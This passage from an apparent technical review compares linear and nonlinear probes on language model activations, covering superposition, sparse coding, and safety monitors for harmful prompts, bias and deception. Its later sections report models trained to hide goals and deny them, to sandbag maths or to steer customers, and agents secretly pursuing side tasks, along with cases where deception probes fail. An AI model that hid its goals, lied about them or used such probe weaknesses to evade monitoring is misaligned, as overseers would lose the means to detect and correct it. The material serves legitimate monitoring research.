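The five unrecovered cases are also weak evidence, because the neural network can miss an answer that is clearly present. For naming capitals with the base version of Gemma 2, the logit lens succeeded 93% of the time and the neural network never did. Nadaf tested the network on countries that were not in its training data, and a network can hardly learn to produce "Paris" if that was never an answer in training.

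The scoring also differs between steering and reading. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in a short output, usually up to five tokens, but the lens counts as correct only if it predicts the answer's first token as the next token. Some of the gap may come from models outputting a few other words before the answer.

### Does the architecture make factors linear?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear probes succeed because of how transformers are built. The unembedding reads activations linearly, and so does the part of an attention head that copies information between token positions, once the attention weights are fixed. According to the paper, any feature that passes through these parts must occupy a fixed direction, or a fixed set of directions, regardless of context.

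In their proof, a feature is communicable if some fixed weighted sum of the activation, w·h, gives its value in every context. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, w·h is the same for both, so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. Everything relevant to the feature therefore lies along w, which does not depend on the context.

By definition, a feature is communicable only if a linear probe with weights w can read it, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a model also holds factors that no linear probe can read. The argument depends mainly on an assumption outside the proof, that the factors we care about have to pass through a linear reader.

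Saurez and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the linear unembedding. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a regular circular pattern, and the linear probe then succeeded too. These results are good evidence that a linear unembedding encourages linear storage. They are also a clear example of a transformer holding and using information that a linear probe mostly cannot read.

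In an ordinary transformer, the argument is strongest at the last layer. Suppose we ask a model whether a request is harmful. The score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is a weighted sum of the last activation's entries (after rescaling), so it is a linear probe for the answer the model is about to give. But if the model holds information that it is not about to express, the last layer need not have a linear direction for that information.

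Safety probes often read a middle layer, where the argument is weaker because the next component to use the activation may be nonlinear. Take the stored factors b₁ and b₂ from the example of wrong answers, each +1 or −1. Two neurons in the next layer can compute

max(0, b₁ + b₂) + max(0, −b₁ − b₂) = |b₁ + b₂|

which is 2 when the factors agree and 0 when they differ. The model can therefore keep b₁ and b₂ separate for many layers, with no direction for their XOR, and work it out when it is needed. The result then becomes linearly readable if the layer writes this sum back into the activation. A probe at one layer can be blind to a factor that a probe one layer later reads perfectly.

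Attention can also use information that linear probes cannot read. An attention head computes how strongly one token attends to another by multiplying a weighted sum of one token's activation by a weighted sum of the other's, and adding up many such products. The head can therefore respond to whether two factors agree even if no activation contains their XOR. Saurez and colleagues accept that features that rely on this mechanism may not follow their theorem.

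The Othello-GPT results fit the argument where it applies. Predicting legal moves depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and the model stores that linearly. The task doesn't depend on whether a disc is black or white, so the architecture doesn't favour making colour readable by a linear probe.

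## Why can a linearly stored factor still be linearly unreadable?

Linear probes could not read the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT because the model stored only the two factors that determine it. A linear probe can also fail on a factor that has its own direction. If a model stores more factors than its activations have dimensions, the directions overlap, and a probe for one factor also picks up others.

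### More factors than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes superposition as representing more features than neurons, at the cost of interference when features occur together. We can write the activation as

y = Wz

where z lists the values of all the factors and each column of W is the direction of one factor. This is the same sum as in the ICA model, x = As, except that W has more columns than rows. With three factors in two dimensions, for example, an activation gives two equations for three unknowns. No inverse matrix exists, and infinitely many values of z fit the same activation.

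The factors may still be recoverable if z is sparse, meaning that only a few factors are active on any one input. If at most k factors are active at once and every set of 2k columns of W is linearly independent, no two such z give the same activation y, so y determines z. But finding z generally takes a nonlinear method, because the equations to solve depend on which factors are active.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of directions, y = Wz. Linear access means that each factor has a fixed vector b_i that reads it, so that b_i·y ≈ z_i. When W has full column rank, representation implies access, as in the earlier derivation. With more factors than dimensions it doesn't. The probe's score is

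b_i·y = (b_i·w_i) z_i + Σ (b_i·w_j) z_j

where w_i is the ith column of W and the sum runs over all the other factors. The term with z_i is the signal, and the sum is interference.

If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a cat probe can avoid interference from "happy" by pointing at right angles to the happy direction, and it can still respond to cats. But in 4,096 dimensions, a probe can be at right angles to at most 4,095 independent directions, so with a million factors some interference is unavoidable.

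### Why this differs from zero covariance

When factors are uncorrelated, each one has a nonzero covariance with the activation, as in the full-rank case, so a labelled probe still has a signal to learn from. The XOR example had no such signal. Extra dimensions can reduce interference, but they would not help a linear probe read an XOR that the model never stores.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two factors in one dimension:

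y = z₁ − z₂

Suppose y = z₁ − z₂, where each factor is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear prediction of z₁ from y explains half of z₁'s variance, however rare the factors are. A nonlinear decoder can take the positive part of y as z₁ and the size of the negative part as z₂. This decoder is wrong only when both factors are active, so at p = 1% it explains 99% of the variance.

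The problem gets much worse with more factors. For uncorrelated factors, the shares of variance that the best linear probes explain add up to the rank of W. The average share therefore can't exceed the number of dimensions divided by the number of factors. For a million factors in 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 0.4%.

Explained variance can understate how well a linear probe detects a factor. In the one-dimensional example, z₁ is active exactly when y is above ½, except when both factors are active. A linear score with a threshold therefore detects z₁ as well as the nonlinear decoder does, and its AUC at p = 1% is 0.995. The score misses half of the variance because it also falls when z₂ is active, but this causes no false positives. Shi and colleagues correctly warn that a feature may be present despite a low linear-probe score, and when that score is explained variance, the probe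 may still detect the feature well.

### How many dimensions does a linear readout need?

Garg and colleagues compare the number of dimensions that linear and nonlinear methods need to read m factors when at most k are active. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) evaluate the formulas for a million factors with 100 active at once.

| Method | Growth in the number of dimensions | A million factors, 100 active |
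|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recovery | k log(m/k) is enough | about 920 |
| Linear recovery | (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary | about 20,000 |

A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

The k² arises because interference from the active factors adds up. To keep the total below some error ε, each of the k active factors may contribute at most about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so d has to be around k²/ε², times a logarithm. Garg and colleagues prove that no other choice of directions and probes needs far fewer dimensions. The same growth applies to yes/no factors when each probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, even if the probe has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU.

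These numbers depend on strong assumptions. There is no noise, and the nonlinear method is given a well-chosen W. The linear probes must read all million factors at once, within a fixed error, on every possible combination of up to 100 active factors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues set the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so the results are only rough orders of magnitude. The theorem behind the 20,000 applies only when the tolerated error is above k^1.5 × √5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. The factors lie between −1 and 1, so the 20,000 is an extrapolation. Nobody knows how many factors a real language model stores or how many are active at once.

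Requiring success on every combination matters a lot. In the worst case all the interference has the same sign, but on a typical input much of it cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for random directions and any fixed set of active factors, linear probes read every factor to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

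d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

when there is no noise. This grows with k instead of k². With ε = ½ and δ = 1%, it still gives about 15,300 dimensions for the example, because all million readings have to be right at the same time.

A safety team may need to read only one of the million factors. Suppose the factors' directions are random unit vectors and each active factor has the value 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference from 100 active factors has a standard deviation of √(100/4096) ≈ 0.16. A single probe with its threshold at ½ then makes a mistake on about 0.07% of inputs. If we ran such a probe for each of the million factors, we would get about 690 false detections per input alongside the 100 real ones. The bounds are therefore a much bigger problem for listing every factor in an activation than for monitoring one. Random directions are a favourable assumption, however, because features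 that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, as Vompa notes.

### New combinations of familiar factors

Interference can also go unnoticed in training and cause errors later. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse a toy case with three factors stored in two dimensions, where at most two factors are active at once. Suppose the factors' direction vectors are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others. Active factors take values between 0 and 1, and the probe has to detect whether the first factor, z₁, is above ½.

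In the training data, factor 2 occurs with factor 1 or with factor 3, but factors 1 and 3 never occur together. A linear probe can then classify every training example correctly with the score

z₁ − z₃/2

and a threshold of ½. The interference from z₃ does no harm, because z₁ is zero whenever z₃ is active. When factors 1 and 3 do occur together, z₃ lowers the score, and the probe misses half of the inputs on which z₁ is above ½. Its accuracy on this combination is 75%, and all of its errors are false negatives, which is the dangerous kind for a safety monitor.

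Adding the new combination to the training data would help. A probe with the score z₁ − z₂/4 − z₃/4 and a threshold of 3/8 is right about 94% of the time when factor 1 occurs with either of the others. No linear probe is right every time, but a nonlinear decoder can be, because each pair of factors fills its own sector of the plane, so a point's sector identifies which factors are active.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then simulated between 50 and 10,000 factors with random directions, usually with ten active at a time. In training, the target factor occurred only with factors from one half of the list, and in the test only with factors from the other half. They compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders and with classical sparse coding, which looks for the h that minimises

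½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|h_i|

The squared term measures how badly h reconstructs the activation, and the other term penalises active factors. Sparse coding solves this problem separately for each activation, in a hundred or more small steps. A standard sparse autoencoder instead computes h in a single pass through a trained encoder.

Given the true W, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activations contained the necessary information. When sparse coding learned W from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more factors, it did worse than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly.

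The linear probe failed only partially. With 10,000 factors, its AUC for the target factor was still about 0.93 on new combinations, although the average correlation between the true factors and their linear readings had fallen to 0.07. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as a warning that a probe can do well on one label even when linear readings fail to recover the factors in general. The AUC is more relevant for a team that cares about only that label.

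### Why the sparse autoencoders failed

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its encoder activates the wrong factors or because its dictionary, the learned version of W, contains the wrong directions. To tell which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding, but this hardly helped. With 5,000 factors, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. One type of autoencoder activated about 120 factors per input instead of ten, and fewer than 1% of them were correct. Another type, which keeps only the k largest values, activated the right number, but only 3% of those were correct.

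That second type, called Top-K, did learn good directions when there were only 100 factors, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary also learned wrong directions at 5,000 factors. The difficulty therefore seems to be learning a large dictionary by any of these methods, not something specific to autoencoders.

In their conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the single-pass encoder and report that sparse coding improved results substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. They blame the dictionary instead in their revised paper, and their experiments support that explanation better. Vompa still sees the encoder as a limit, because a single pass followed by ReLU is subject to the same bounds as a linear probe. He suggests that a language model could pack its factors too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to read, since transformers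 can in principle carry out sparse recovery step by step.

### Results on language models

In a real model the true W is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how well each method supports text classification. They used eight datasets, with topics such as occupations, product reviews and programming languages. The table gives average accuracy and uses their corrected figures for Gemma.

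| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the Top-K autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. But its average lead over the linear probe was less than 0.2 percentage points on both models. If superposition kept linear probes from reading these concepts, we would expect a larger gap, unless the learned dictionaries were too poor to show it. The test also leaves out new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the most trouble. Probes failed on these in the simulations, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not check whether probes on real models fail too, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

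### Sparsity in place of independence

Ordinary ICA can't solve this problem either, because it returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) explains that whitening reduces ICA to finding a rotation only if W has no more columns than rows.

Overcomplete ICA allows more sources than dimensions. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) work out when independence alone determines W, up to the order and scale of its columns. If no source is Gaussian, independence determines W as long as no two columns are parallel. If one source is Gaussian, it determines almost every W with up to d(d − 1)/2 columns in d dimensions, or about 8.4 million columns for 4,096 dimensions. If two sources are Gaussian, it doesn't determine W, as in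 ordinary ICA.

So the exact distribution would be enough to determine the directions of a million independent factors. But to find them, the algorithm of Podosinnikova and colleagues would have to build more than a million matrices, each with about 8.4 million distinct entries, for a total of more than 8 trillion numbers. Even knowing W exactly wouldn't give the factor values, because W has no inverse. Recovering them requires a further assumption, such as sparsity.

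Sparse coding can use sparsity for both steps. Podosinnikova and colleagues point out that ICA becomes standard sparse coding if we assume the sources follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. But the two methods can choose different axes. In the earlier example of four points at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), each point needs one active factor along the original axes and two along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Sparse coding therefore chooses the original axes, while ICA chooses the rotated ones.

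If the real factors are temperature and size, and every text is about just one of them, the factors are uncorrelated but dependent. Sparse coding can recover them because it assumes that only a few factors are active at once, while ICA's assumption of independence rules them out. ICA is the better fit if the real factors are two independent variables that are always +1 or −1, because both are then active in every text, which violates sparse coding's assumption.

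Compressed sensing, the theory behind the figure of 920 dimensions, assumes W is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that unrealistic for neural networks, which is why sparse coding has to learn W from data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a condition under which the right dictionary can be distinguished from others. If the data contain a rich enough set of combinations of factors, any other dictionary that is efficient in both its size and the number of features it uses needs at least twice as many features as the right one on some inputs. Data in which certain factors never occur together may not meet this condition.

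### When concepts are correlated in the training data

Real text rarely contains all combinations of concepts equally often. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when two concepts tend to occur together. The researchers used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied the correlation between pairs such as "positive" and "science", and trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

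The probes matched the true concepts much better than the autoencoders did. Without the correlation, a linear probe for each concept was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, so the model stored the concepts in a linearly readable form. The probes' performance was fairly steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined, as we would expect if a probe for positive sentiment starts to use science as a clue. One kind of autoencoder, which learns from contrasts between texts, stayed steady until the correlation reached 1, but it started from a lower level than the probes.

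Most autoencoder features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's predictions of a concept kept improving noticeably until it could use at least ten features. A monitor that used only the best-matching feature would lose information that a probe on the full activation could use.

Features that responded to one concept could still affect others. Mueller and colleagues steered the models by setting one feature to five times its maximum value, then used probes on the last layer to measure the effects. Even when the correlation in the training data was only 0.1, the effect on the target concept was on average 0.25 to 0.33 times the total effect on unrelated concepts. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The side effects were therefore predictable, but neither a clean match between feature and concept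 nor the absence of interactions showed that a feature controlled only one concept.

The experiment used sentences generated from a grammar and covered only four concepts, so a correlation of 0.5 is not a safe limit in general. It also tested correlated concepts, not ones that are uncorrelated but dependent. Mueller and colleagues note that a few examples in which two concepts don't occur together are enough in principle to tell them apart, but most of the methods they tested needed more in practice.

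## Do nonlinear probes detect more harm, deception or bias?

Nonlinear probes detect slightly more harmful prompts than linear ones on average, and noticeably more in a few categories. They usually detect deception about as well as linear probes, with one clear exception so far. They mostly do worse at detecting demographic information in small samples. In several experiments where probes failed, the likely cause was a change in the data or a doubtful label, and a more flexible probe did not help.

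### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Unrestricted polynomial probes soon need an impractical number of weights. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, get around this with truncated polynomial classifiers, which build the higher-degree terms from a small number of directions. If x is the activation averaged over the tokens of a prompt, the score is

b + w·x + Σ λ_kr (u_kr·x)^k

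where the sum runs over the degrees k from 2 to 5 and, for each degree, over 64 directions u_kr. Each direction has its own weight λ_kr. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each of the remaining terms projects the activation onto a direction and raises the result to a power.

Squaring a single projection u·x produces every product x_i x_j, with weight u_i u_j. The probe builds the weights for all pairs of coordinates from 64 such patterns, so it can't set each pair's weight independently (the weights are "low-rank"). In Gemma 3 27B, where an activation has 5,376 numbers, the whole probe has about 1.4 million weights, while an unrestricted fifth-degree polynomial would have more than 10¹⁸.

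The restriction does no harm in the simple examples from earlier. One squared projection detects a factor that changes only the spread along a direction. Two are enough for an XOR of b₁ and b₂, because

b₁b₂ = ((b₁ + b₂)² − (b₁ − b₂)²)/4

Oldfield and colleagues found that a single direction per degree often did no better than a linear probe on real activations, and they recommend using at least 32 directions per degree.

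They train the probe one degree at a time. They start with an ordinary linear probe and freeze it, then train the squared terms to reduce the cross-entropy of the combined score, then freeze those and train the cubed terms. Cutting the polynomial off after any degree leaves a working probe, and cutting it off after the first degree gives back exactly the linear probe, which makes the comparison with linear probes unusually direct. A better fit to the training data is little evidence that the added terms are useful, because each new term can be given a weight of zero, so adding it need not worsen the fit.

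A monitor can compute the linear score first, then add higher-degree terms one degree at a time only while the probability of harm is still close to one half. In the experiments, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

### Harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to fool safety filters. The table gives F1 scores on the test set. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and a perfect score is 100. The quadratic probe in the table uses only squared projections, and the neural network has about as many weights as the polynomial.

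| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Neural network | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The fifth-degree polynomial beats the linear probe on all four models, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, a score near 88% has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, although a comparison of two probes on the same prompts is more precise. The scores are averages over five training runs, which reduces the variation from training but not from the choice of test prompts.

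Whether degrees above two are needed depends on the model. On gpt-oss-20b, the quadratic probe gets only about a third of the polynomial probe's improvement over the linear probe. On Gemma it gets nearly all of that improvement, and on Llama it does better than the polynomial probe. On Qwen it does worse than the linear probe.

The gains were larger on validation prompts, a random fifth of the training collection that the researchers held back. There the polynomial raised F1 from 95.77 to 97.62 on Qwen and from 95.10 to 97.18 on Llama, closing over 40% of the gap to a perfect score. So the activations contained information about the label that the linear probe had not used. But almost none of the improvement on Qwen carried over to the test set, so much of what the higher-degree terms learned on that model was probably specific to how the training prompts were written.

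The choice of layer matters about as much as the choice of probe. The Llama scores in the table come from layer 16, the better of the two layers in the main comparison. When Oldfield and colleagues tried more layers, both probes had their best validation scores at layer 12. On the test set, the linear probe scored 84.62 at that layer and the polynomial probe 84.78, a gain of 0.16 points compared with 1.24 at layer 16. The linear probe at layer 12 also does slightly better than the polynomial probe at layer 16. Some information that only a nonlinear probe can read at one layer may be linearly readable at another, as we would expect from the earlier example of two neurons computing an XOR.

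### What the average hides

An average improvement of one point can come from a large improvement on a rare kind of harm, and the results on Gemma look more like this than like a one-point improvement everywhere. The fifth-degree polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination.

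If a category makes up 5% of harmful prompts, catching ten more of every hundred prompts in that category raises the overall detection rate by only half a percentage point. A safety team that looked only at the overall rate might therefore reject a probe that fixed a serious weakness. This is the best evidence so far that linear probes miss some kinds of harm more than others.

However, the two categories are the most favourable of many, and the largest differences between small groups of prompts are partly luck. If a category had 80 test prompts, a ten-point difference would be eight prompts. The figures come from layer 40 of Gemma, where the linear probe's overall F1 was 86.86, more than a point below its score at layer 32. A probe can also become more accurate on a category of mostly harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts of every kind.

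Results on another dataset make that last explanation less likely as a general account. Oldfield and colleagues ran the Gemma probes trained on WildGuardMix, without retraining, on about 5,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. The polynomial probe caught 82.2% of toxic prompts, compared with 78.7% for the linear probe. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts, 8.0% compared with 12.5%, or about 200 fewer false alarms. Lowering the linear probe's threshold could catch more toxic prompts but could not reduce false alarms. A neural network of the same size also improved on both measures. On a set of texts from OpenAI, the polynomial caught 90.0% of the harmful ones and the linear probe 85.4%, but their false alarm rates were similar, at 32.0% and 32.6%. The neural network caught almost as many harmful texts as the polynomial there, but had a higher false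 alarm rate than either probe, at 34.5%.

The extra terms don't always overfit to the training collection. They hardly helped on Qwen's test set, but they did help Gemma on prompts from a different source. These results don't show why the terms helped. A polynomial probe could be detecting an XOR of stored factors, detecting a difference in spread, or just fitting a better boundary around several kinds of harm that have little in common.

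### Demographic information in small samples

The results for bias point the other way. In September 2026 Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, compared a linear probe with two nonlinear ones, a kernel classifier and a small neural network. They used BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and looked at gender, race, religion and age. The probe had to tell, for example, whether a sentence was about a man or a woman. (A model has to represent this to understand the sentence, so a successful probe is not evidence of prejudice.)

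Many sentences in real text mention no demographic group. Hai and Li imitated this by mixing in neutral sentences with random labels, so that 10%, 30% or 100% of the sentences carried real information. Six models, four attributes and three mixtures gave 72 settings of 300 sentences each.

| Probe | Median change in AUC from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Settings where it detected the attribute |
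|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 |
| Small neural network | −0.015 | 4 | 53 |
| Kernel classifier | −0.068 | 0 | 46 |

The largest gain was 0.035, for religion, and three of the four gains were on BERT. Hai and Li conclude that, in samples of this size, the extra flexibility adds more error than it removes. That is reasonable for small audits, but the experiment had little chance of finding a large nonlinear advantage.

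In a third of the settings, every sentence was informative and linear probes were already almost perfect. In the others, the random labels put a ceiling on every possible probe. If a fraction α of sentences is informative, a random pair of one positive and one negative example consists of two neutral sentences with probability (1 − α)². No probe can order such a pair better than a coin toss, so the AUC can be at most

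1 − (1 − α)²/2

The ceiling is 0.755 when α is 30% and 0.595 when α is 10%. Hai and Li's main experiment used 30%, and linear probes already reached between 0.67 and 0.73, which leaves room for an improvement of 0.03 to 0.08.

The small sample also favours linear probes. Even the smallest activations in the study have 768 coordinates, so a linear probe has more weights than there are sentences. An unrestricted quadratic probe would add about 295,000 weights. Oldfield and colleagues trained on more than 200 times as many examples.

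Hai and Li also prove that a linear probe is the best possible one, but their assumptions guarantee this. They assume that the activations of each group have a Gaussian distribution, with different means μ₁ and μ₀ but the same covariance matrix C. The best possible score is then the log of the ratio of the two densities:

log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀC⁻¹x + constant

The squared terms cancel because both groups have the same C. If the covariance matrices were C₁ and C₀ instead, the term

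½ xᵀ(C₀⁻¹ − C₁⁻¹)x

would remain, and a linear probe could not use it. Gaussian distributions with equal covariances differ only in their means, so the model leaves out differences of spread, XORs and everything else that a linear probe could miss. The proof therefore can't tell us whether real activations contain such a signal.

The study's closest test of bias in the ordinary sense used 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations that are mostly male or mostly female in US statistics. A linear gender probe trained only on sentences mentioning men and women separated the two kinds of occupation with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. This is good evidence that models associate occupations with gender along a direction that linear probes can find. A linear probe trained directly on the occupation sentences reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model, but with so few occupations, it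 might have learned little more than how to recognize each one.

### Deception

The best-known deception probes are linear. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained several on Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether they could detect the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. According to the summary in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), logistic regression was the best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text, ahead of the difference of means and probes on sparse autoencoder features. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the AUCs as 0.96 to 0.999. Those scores would be hard for a nonlinear probe to beat, but they don't come from a comparison with one.

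Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, FIBS, has about 163,000 conversations, half of which end with the assistant stating something it should know to be false. They trained four kinds of probe on nine models and tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent works on an ordinary task and, in some runs, secretly pursues another. After each of the agent's steps, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe scored the answers "Yes" and "No" separately, and the difference between the scores measured how suspicious the step was.

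On the larger models, the AUCs of the four probes were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3.

| Probe | What it reads | AUC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, each layer separately | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | One token, each layer separately | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | All tokens of the last exchange, six layers together | 0.98 |
| Small transformer | All tokens of the last exchange, six layers together | 0.98 |

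The linear probe and the small neural network use the same activations, so the rise from 0.89 to 0.94 between them is the fairest measure of what nonlinearity adds. This gain is substantial and the clearest so far for deception, although it comes from one model and one benchmark. The other two probes also use more tokens and combine layers, so we can't attribute their further gain to nonlinearity alone.

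The covariance probe uses second-order information directly. It compresses the activations at each token to a few numbers and computes their mean and covariance over the tokens of an exchange. Its score is a weighted sum of the means and of features derived from the covariances. It can therefore detect when two features vary together within an exchange, even if their averages look normal.

A second test supports the view that reading more text matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues found questions that a model always answered the same way, then gave it a hint that changed its answer. The probes had to detect that the new answer contradicted the model's belief. The two probes that read many tokens consistently beat the two that read only one, including the neural network. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probes had an AUC of at least 0.98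 on every model except the smallest.

AUC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use a single threshold. When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, the covariance probe caught more of the suspicious steps than the other probes on both Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen model, even though the probes' AUCs on Qwen were close.

### A linear probe for an XOR

The success of the linear probes in this study is surprising. Most FIBS conversations end with a question like "Did you answer accurately?" If the assistant's earlier answer was honest, "No" is false, and if it was dishonest, "Yes" is false. Whether the final reply is false is therefore the XOR of two simpler factors, the honesty of the earlier answer and the choice of "Yes" or "No". If the four combinations were equally common and the model stored only those two factors, a linear probe would have no signal to learn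 from.

A term for the agent's behaviour alone cancels in the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", as in the earlier analysis of contrast-consistent search. A linear probe therefore needs a term for the combination of behaviour and reply.

On the largest models, most of the probes had AUCs above 0.90, so these models evidently store something like "this reply is false" along a direction. That fits Marks's finding that LLaMA-2-13B stored unexpected XORs, though here the information has an obvious use. All four probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Adding nonlinearity did not fix this, which suggests that small models don't compute this information in a form the probes could use.

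The model's own choice between the two answers is also a linear readout of its last activation, and it needs no training. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that the model would admit to lying with the probability that it would deny it. On models trained to deny a hidden goal, this comparison had a median AUC of 0.913, while the small transformer probe had 0.908. But the comparison detected fewer of the agents' hidden actions than the best probe.

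### When the lies change

A linear probe that works on one kind of lie may fail on another, even when both are linearly readable, because the model represents them along different directions. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on four quite different kinds of lie. The deceptive training answers were all fabrications in the Mistral experiment, but also included omissions and exaggerations in the Gemma experiment. One probe was a truncated polynomial classifier of degree two. The table gives AUCs for probes placed about two thirds of the way through each model.

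| Kind of lie | Mistral, linear | Mistral, quadratic | Gemma, linear | Gemma, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents itself as human or as an AI | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Picks an answer it believes is wrong, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

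Neither probe performs well overall. On average, the quadratic probe does worse for Mistral and better for Gemma, but nearly all of its advantage on Gemma comes from the last row. There it improves from worse than chance to roughly chance, which is still useless for monitoring.

The probe with an AUC of 0.13 still captures relevant information, because reversing the sign of its score would give an AUC of 0.87. A model that denies dangerous knowledge differs from one that admits it along the probe's direction, but with the opposite sign to the lies in the training data. Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer. We can't expect higher-degree terms to correct it, because nothing in the training data shows that the sign should change.

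To find out what a linear probe could achieve with the right data, the study trained a fresh one on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. These probes read the activations at a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table. They can be compared with another linear probe in the study, which reads the activations at the same question but was trained on the original lies. That probe's average AUC was 0.41 on Mistral and 0.50 on Gemma, while the fresh probes averaged 0.93 and 0.77.

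Both probes are linear and read the same question, so most of that gap must come from the change in the data. The fresh probes may be relying on quirks in each test set, which makes 0.93 an optimistic estimate of how well anyone could detect lying itself. It still shows that linear probes can separate the lies from the honest answers. The evidence is less clear for cases where a model chose an answer it believed to be wrong. Even a fresh linear probe reached only 0.61 on Gemma in those cases, and nobody has reported results for a nonlinear probe trained on the same examples.

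### When the label is doubtful

A probe can also seem to fail because the label doesn't match anything the model represents. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into this problem with eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They counted each denial as a lie. Their transformer probe had AUCs above 0.90 on five versions, but only 0.63 on one that was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

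The probe reached 0.93 on the same model once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. One suggested explanation is that, without such an example, the model may not believe it has the goal. Its denial would then be false but not a lie, so a probe for known falsehoods should not flag it.

Another version steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users, with a false alarm rate of 2% in each case. With free users, the model may again be acting as a character with no hidden goal. A team that labelled every denial as a lie would conclude that the probe misses many lies, but a more flexible probe would not establish what the model believes.

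How researchers define a label can also determine whether a linear probe can learn it. Bajwa and Poesio study sycophancy using conversations in which a user makes a claim and the assistant agrees with or contradicts it. They call a reply sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim, and candid if it agrees with a true claim or corrects a false one. If the model stores "the assistant agrees" and "the claim is true" as two factors, a straight line can separate the sycophantic replies from both kinds of candid reply. If we added replies that contradict true claims and changed the label to "the reply is false", the label would be an XOR of the same two factors, and a linear probe could miss it unless the model stored the XOR separately.

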